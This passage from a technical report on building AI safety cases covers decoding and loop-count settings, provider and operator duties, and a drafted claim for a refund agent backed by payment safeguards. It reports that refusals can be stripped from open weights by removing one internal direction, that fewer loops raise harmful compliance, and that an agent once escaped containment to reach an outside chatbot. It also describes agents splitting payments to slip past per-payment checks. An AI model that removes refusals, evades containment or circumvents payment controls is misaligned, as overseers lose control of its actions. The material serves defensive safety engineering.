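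**Nobody controls open weights after release.** This is the strongest objection, and it succeeds against the developer's case for releasing a model. Anyone who downloads the weights can choose any temperature, and can also remove refusals much more directly. In one experiment in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026), removing a single direction from a small model's internal state cut its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 95% to 13%. A developer that releases weights therefore has to argue that the model would be acceptably safe even if users removed its refusals, and can't rely on refusals at a recommended temperature. The objection doesn't apply to a company that runs the same model on its own servers, because that company controls the settings.

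Decoding settings such as T = 0.7 and top-p of 0.95 only describe what the company tested. Listing them may make a safety case look more exact than its evidence, but leaving them out would not make the estimate any more accurate. False precision is a problem in the reported results, however. If a company reports failure rates of 0.10% at T = 0.7 and 0.12% at T = 0.8, readers may take the difference for a real effect when the data can't distinguish the two. Reporting upper bounds and the number of runs avoids this.

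### Three ways to include decoding

Suppose a company wants to show that its agent's failure rate is at most 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. It could write the claim in three ways:

| Claim covers | Runs needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One exact configuration | 3,000 | Any change leaves the agent without direct evidence |
| A tested range, with four temperatures | 12,000 | Failures may peak between the tested values |
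| The worst permitted setting | 3,000, plus a search for that setting | The search may pick the wrong one |

**One exact configuration** takes the least work to cover and suits an agent whose settings rarely change. The exact values can be hard to state for a hosted model because the customer may not know them. The operator can then identify the configuration by its route and date, for example "Claude Fable 5.2, called directly from Anthropic at high effort, as served from 1 to 7 December 2026". The case should also list the assumption that the provider hasn't changed its sampling since.

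**A tested range** lets the company adjust the temperature without writing a new case. It needs 3,000 safe runs at each of the four temperatures, because pooled results could look safe even if one temperature were not. The company also has to argue that the risk doesn't spike between the tested values. DeepSeek's violations peaked at T = 0.6, so testing only T = 0 and T = 1 would have missed the peak.

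Testing **the worst permitted setting** would cover every other setting the product allows, but that setting is hard to find when failures are rare. If the true failure rate at one setting is 0.3%, 300 runs there have a 41% chance of showing no failures. There may also be no single worst setting, because low temperatures tend to be worse on claims the agent usually gets wrong and high temperatures tend to be worse on claims it usually gets right.

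This approach works much better when the argument doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. If the agent has no permission to pay more than £200, the company can assume the model attempts a larger payment in every run and still show that none goes through. This argument holds at any temperature, provided the permission system works. An operator should prefer this kind of argument for irreversible actions, and use an exact configuration or a tested range for failures it can't block.

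### Other inference settings

Settings other than temperature and top-p can also be changed without retraining a model. It makes sense for a safety case to include any such setting if a plausible change to it could make the claim false. Reasoning effort and the output limit both qualify, since each can change what an agent does. The case should name the exact model alongside the effort level, because the same level can mean different things on different models.

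*Recurrent-depth* models have another such setting. Most language models apply each layer of weights once, but a recurrent-depth model applies one block of weights several times in a row:

hₖ₊₁ = f(hₖ, x)

Here x is the input, hₖ is the model's internal state after k repetitions, or *loops*, and f is the repeated block. The model computes its token scores from the final state. Whoever runs the model can choose fewer loops to save time and money. The loop count isn't a decoding setting, because it changes the scores themselves rather than how software turns them into text.

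Azizi and colleagues tested how this choice affects safety. They gave small models 260 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones under greedy decoding, and used another model to judge the replies. They excluded repetitive, broken text from the safety results so that nonsense wouldn't count as harmful help. For two of the models, which normally run four loops, the results were:

| Loops | Ouro-1.4B-Thinking: maths solved | Harmful help given | Ouro-2.6B-Thinking: maths solved | Harmful help given |
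|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.5% | 3.8% | 80.0% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 5.4% | 78.3% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 20.5% | 78.3% | 5.4% |
| 1 | 30.8% | 62.2% | 51.7% | 34.4% |

With two loops, the smaller model kept 89% of its accuracy in mathematics but helped with about 53 harmful requests instead of 10. A team that checked only the mathematics score might have accepted the change. The larger model helped with 5.4% of harmful requests, up from 3.5%. That difference is about five requests and could be chance, but the increase at one loop is clear. The minimum number of loops that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another.

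A simple classifier could use the smaller model's internal state to tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost as well after one loop as after four. The later loops mainly turned that information into a refusal. Ordinary models behaved differently. When the researchers removed two of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, it kept 89% of its ability to refuse harmful requests selectively but only 63% of its mathematics score. Results for one way of saving computation therefore don't carry over to another.

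Some recurrent-depth models can set their own stopping point, but this doesn't solve the problem, because they ran almost the same number of loops on harmful requests as on harmless ones. Safety training at randomly chosen depths (numbers of loops) worked better. With standard training, another model, Huginn-0125, gave harmful help 19.4% of the time when it ran four of its 32 loops. With random-depth training, the rate was at most 4.0% at every depth. A developer that trains this way has a good basis for claiming safety across a range of depths. All these models are small and were tested on single requests, so an agent would still need its own tests.

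### Who answers for what

When a provider fixes the sampling settings and an operator adds voting or retries, neither controls the whole system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that safety cases can combine analyses of a whole system with analyses of its components, which suggests a reasonable way to divide responsibility. The provider should be responsible for the component it serves, which means testing the model at the settings customers get, publishing those settings and announcing changes. The operator should be responsible for everything it adds and for the failure rate of the complete agent, which only the operator can measure.

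Suppose a provider correctly reports that its model complies with a certain kind of forbidden request 1% of the time. If an operator's software retries after refusals, the agent will comply more often than that, so the operator can't use the provider's figure as evidence for its own agent.

Majority voting can amplify the effect of a change in the provider's sampling, which neither the provider nor the operator would notice alone. Suppose an agent wrongly pays a particular difficult claim in 45% of single samples, and a sampling change raises this to 55%. If the operator uses the majority of five votes, the rate of wrong payments rises from 41% to 59%. The provider doesn't know about the vote, and the operator doesn't know about the change unless the provider announces it or a regression test reveals it. The operator should state in its safety case that it relies on the provider for notice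 of changes, and ask for a contract that guarantees this notice.

An operator also can't assume that the provider's risk documents cover ordinary failures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers systemic risks from models the company has released and, in some cases, from models it uses internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, these are incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Refunds that a shop pays without approval fall far below that threshold.

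When a hosting service runs an open-weight model, it takes over the provider's duties because it chooses the sampling software and the defaults. A company that runs the model itself has both sets of duties.

### A drafted claim

Suppose the company in the earlier test plan has corrected its refund agent and no longer lets shops change the temperature. Its case could contain this claim:

> With 95% confidence, the agent attempts a payment above £200 without a manager's approval in at most 0.1% of runs. This applies to the configuration below and to claims like those that shops received in November 2026.

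The configuration would be:

- **Model:** the exact version of the open weights and of the serving software
- **Sampling:** T = 0.7, followed by top-p of 0.95, with no other truncation
- **Selection:** one candidate per step, with no scorer or vote
- **Reasoning and length:** reasoning on, with at most 8,192 output tokens per step
- **Retries:** after network errors only
- **Agent:** the exact version of its instructions and tools

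The evidence is 3,000 independent runs without an attempt, which supports an upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate of attempts. To keep the runs as independent as possible, the company uses 3,000 different claims, drawn at random from the November records, and starts each run from a fresh state. Running 30 claims 100 times each would give much weaker evidence.

A rate of 0.1% still means 1,000 unapproved payments in a million runs. If the company can accept only ten, it would need about 300,000 test runs without a failure to show that the agent alone meets that limit, so a separate safeguard is more practical.

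The payment service could refuse any payment above £200 that lacks a code from the managers' approval system. If the agent attempts an unapproved payment in at most 0.1% of runs and the service lets through at most 1% of those attempts, then at most 0.001% of runs (ten in a million) will result in an unapproved payment. The 1% figure would be supported if the service blocked every one of about 300 independent attempts. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company can claim the combined result with only 90% confidence.

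The test of the payment service has to include the kinds of attempt the agent would really make. An agent might split a £350 refund into two payments of £175, and a service that checks each payment separately would approve both. If most of the agent's violations were split payments, the 1% figure would be badly wrong, even if the service had blocked 300 ordinary attempts. The service should check the total paid on each claim, and the company should count split payments as violations when it tests the agent.

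Monitoring can reduce the remaining harm, but only if someone acts on it in time. 日本時事新聞 describes an incident on 20 September in which an OpenAI research agent reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its containment. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. At 10,000 claims a day, the refund agent would handle about 1,000 in that time. The company could hold large payments for a day and check the records daily, so that staff can cancel any unapproved payments before they go out.

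### What reopens the case

If the company changes anything in the listed configuration, the test no longer directly supports the 0.1% figure, and the company has to run it again or explain why the change doesn't matter. A one-sentence explanation might be enough for lowering the output limit on an agent that never comes close to it, but a new model or a second candidate per step would need new runs.

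Other events are reasons to investigate. They include an alarm from the scheduled regression tests, a change in the kinds of claim that customers make, and a discovery that the serving software applied top-p before temperature. A single attempted violation in real work doesn't contradict a rate of 0.1%. But at 10,000 claims a day, that rate would produce 20 or more attempts on only about one day in 290, so the company could use 20 attempts in a day as a threshold for reopening the case.

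The company also needs a plan for what the agent does in the meantime. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause all related training runs immediately if a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the safety case. The shop could keep the agent for small refunds and send every claim above £200 to a person. Relying on the payment service alone would be risky, because if a change made the agent attempt an unapproved payment on every large claim, a service that lets through 1% of those attempts would allow 100 a day.
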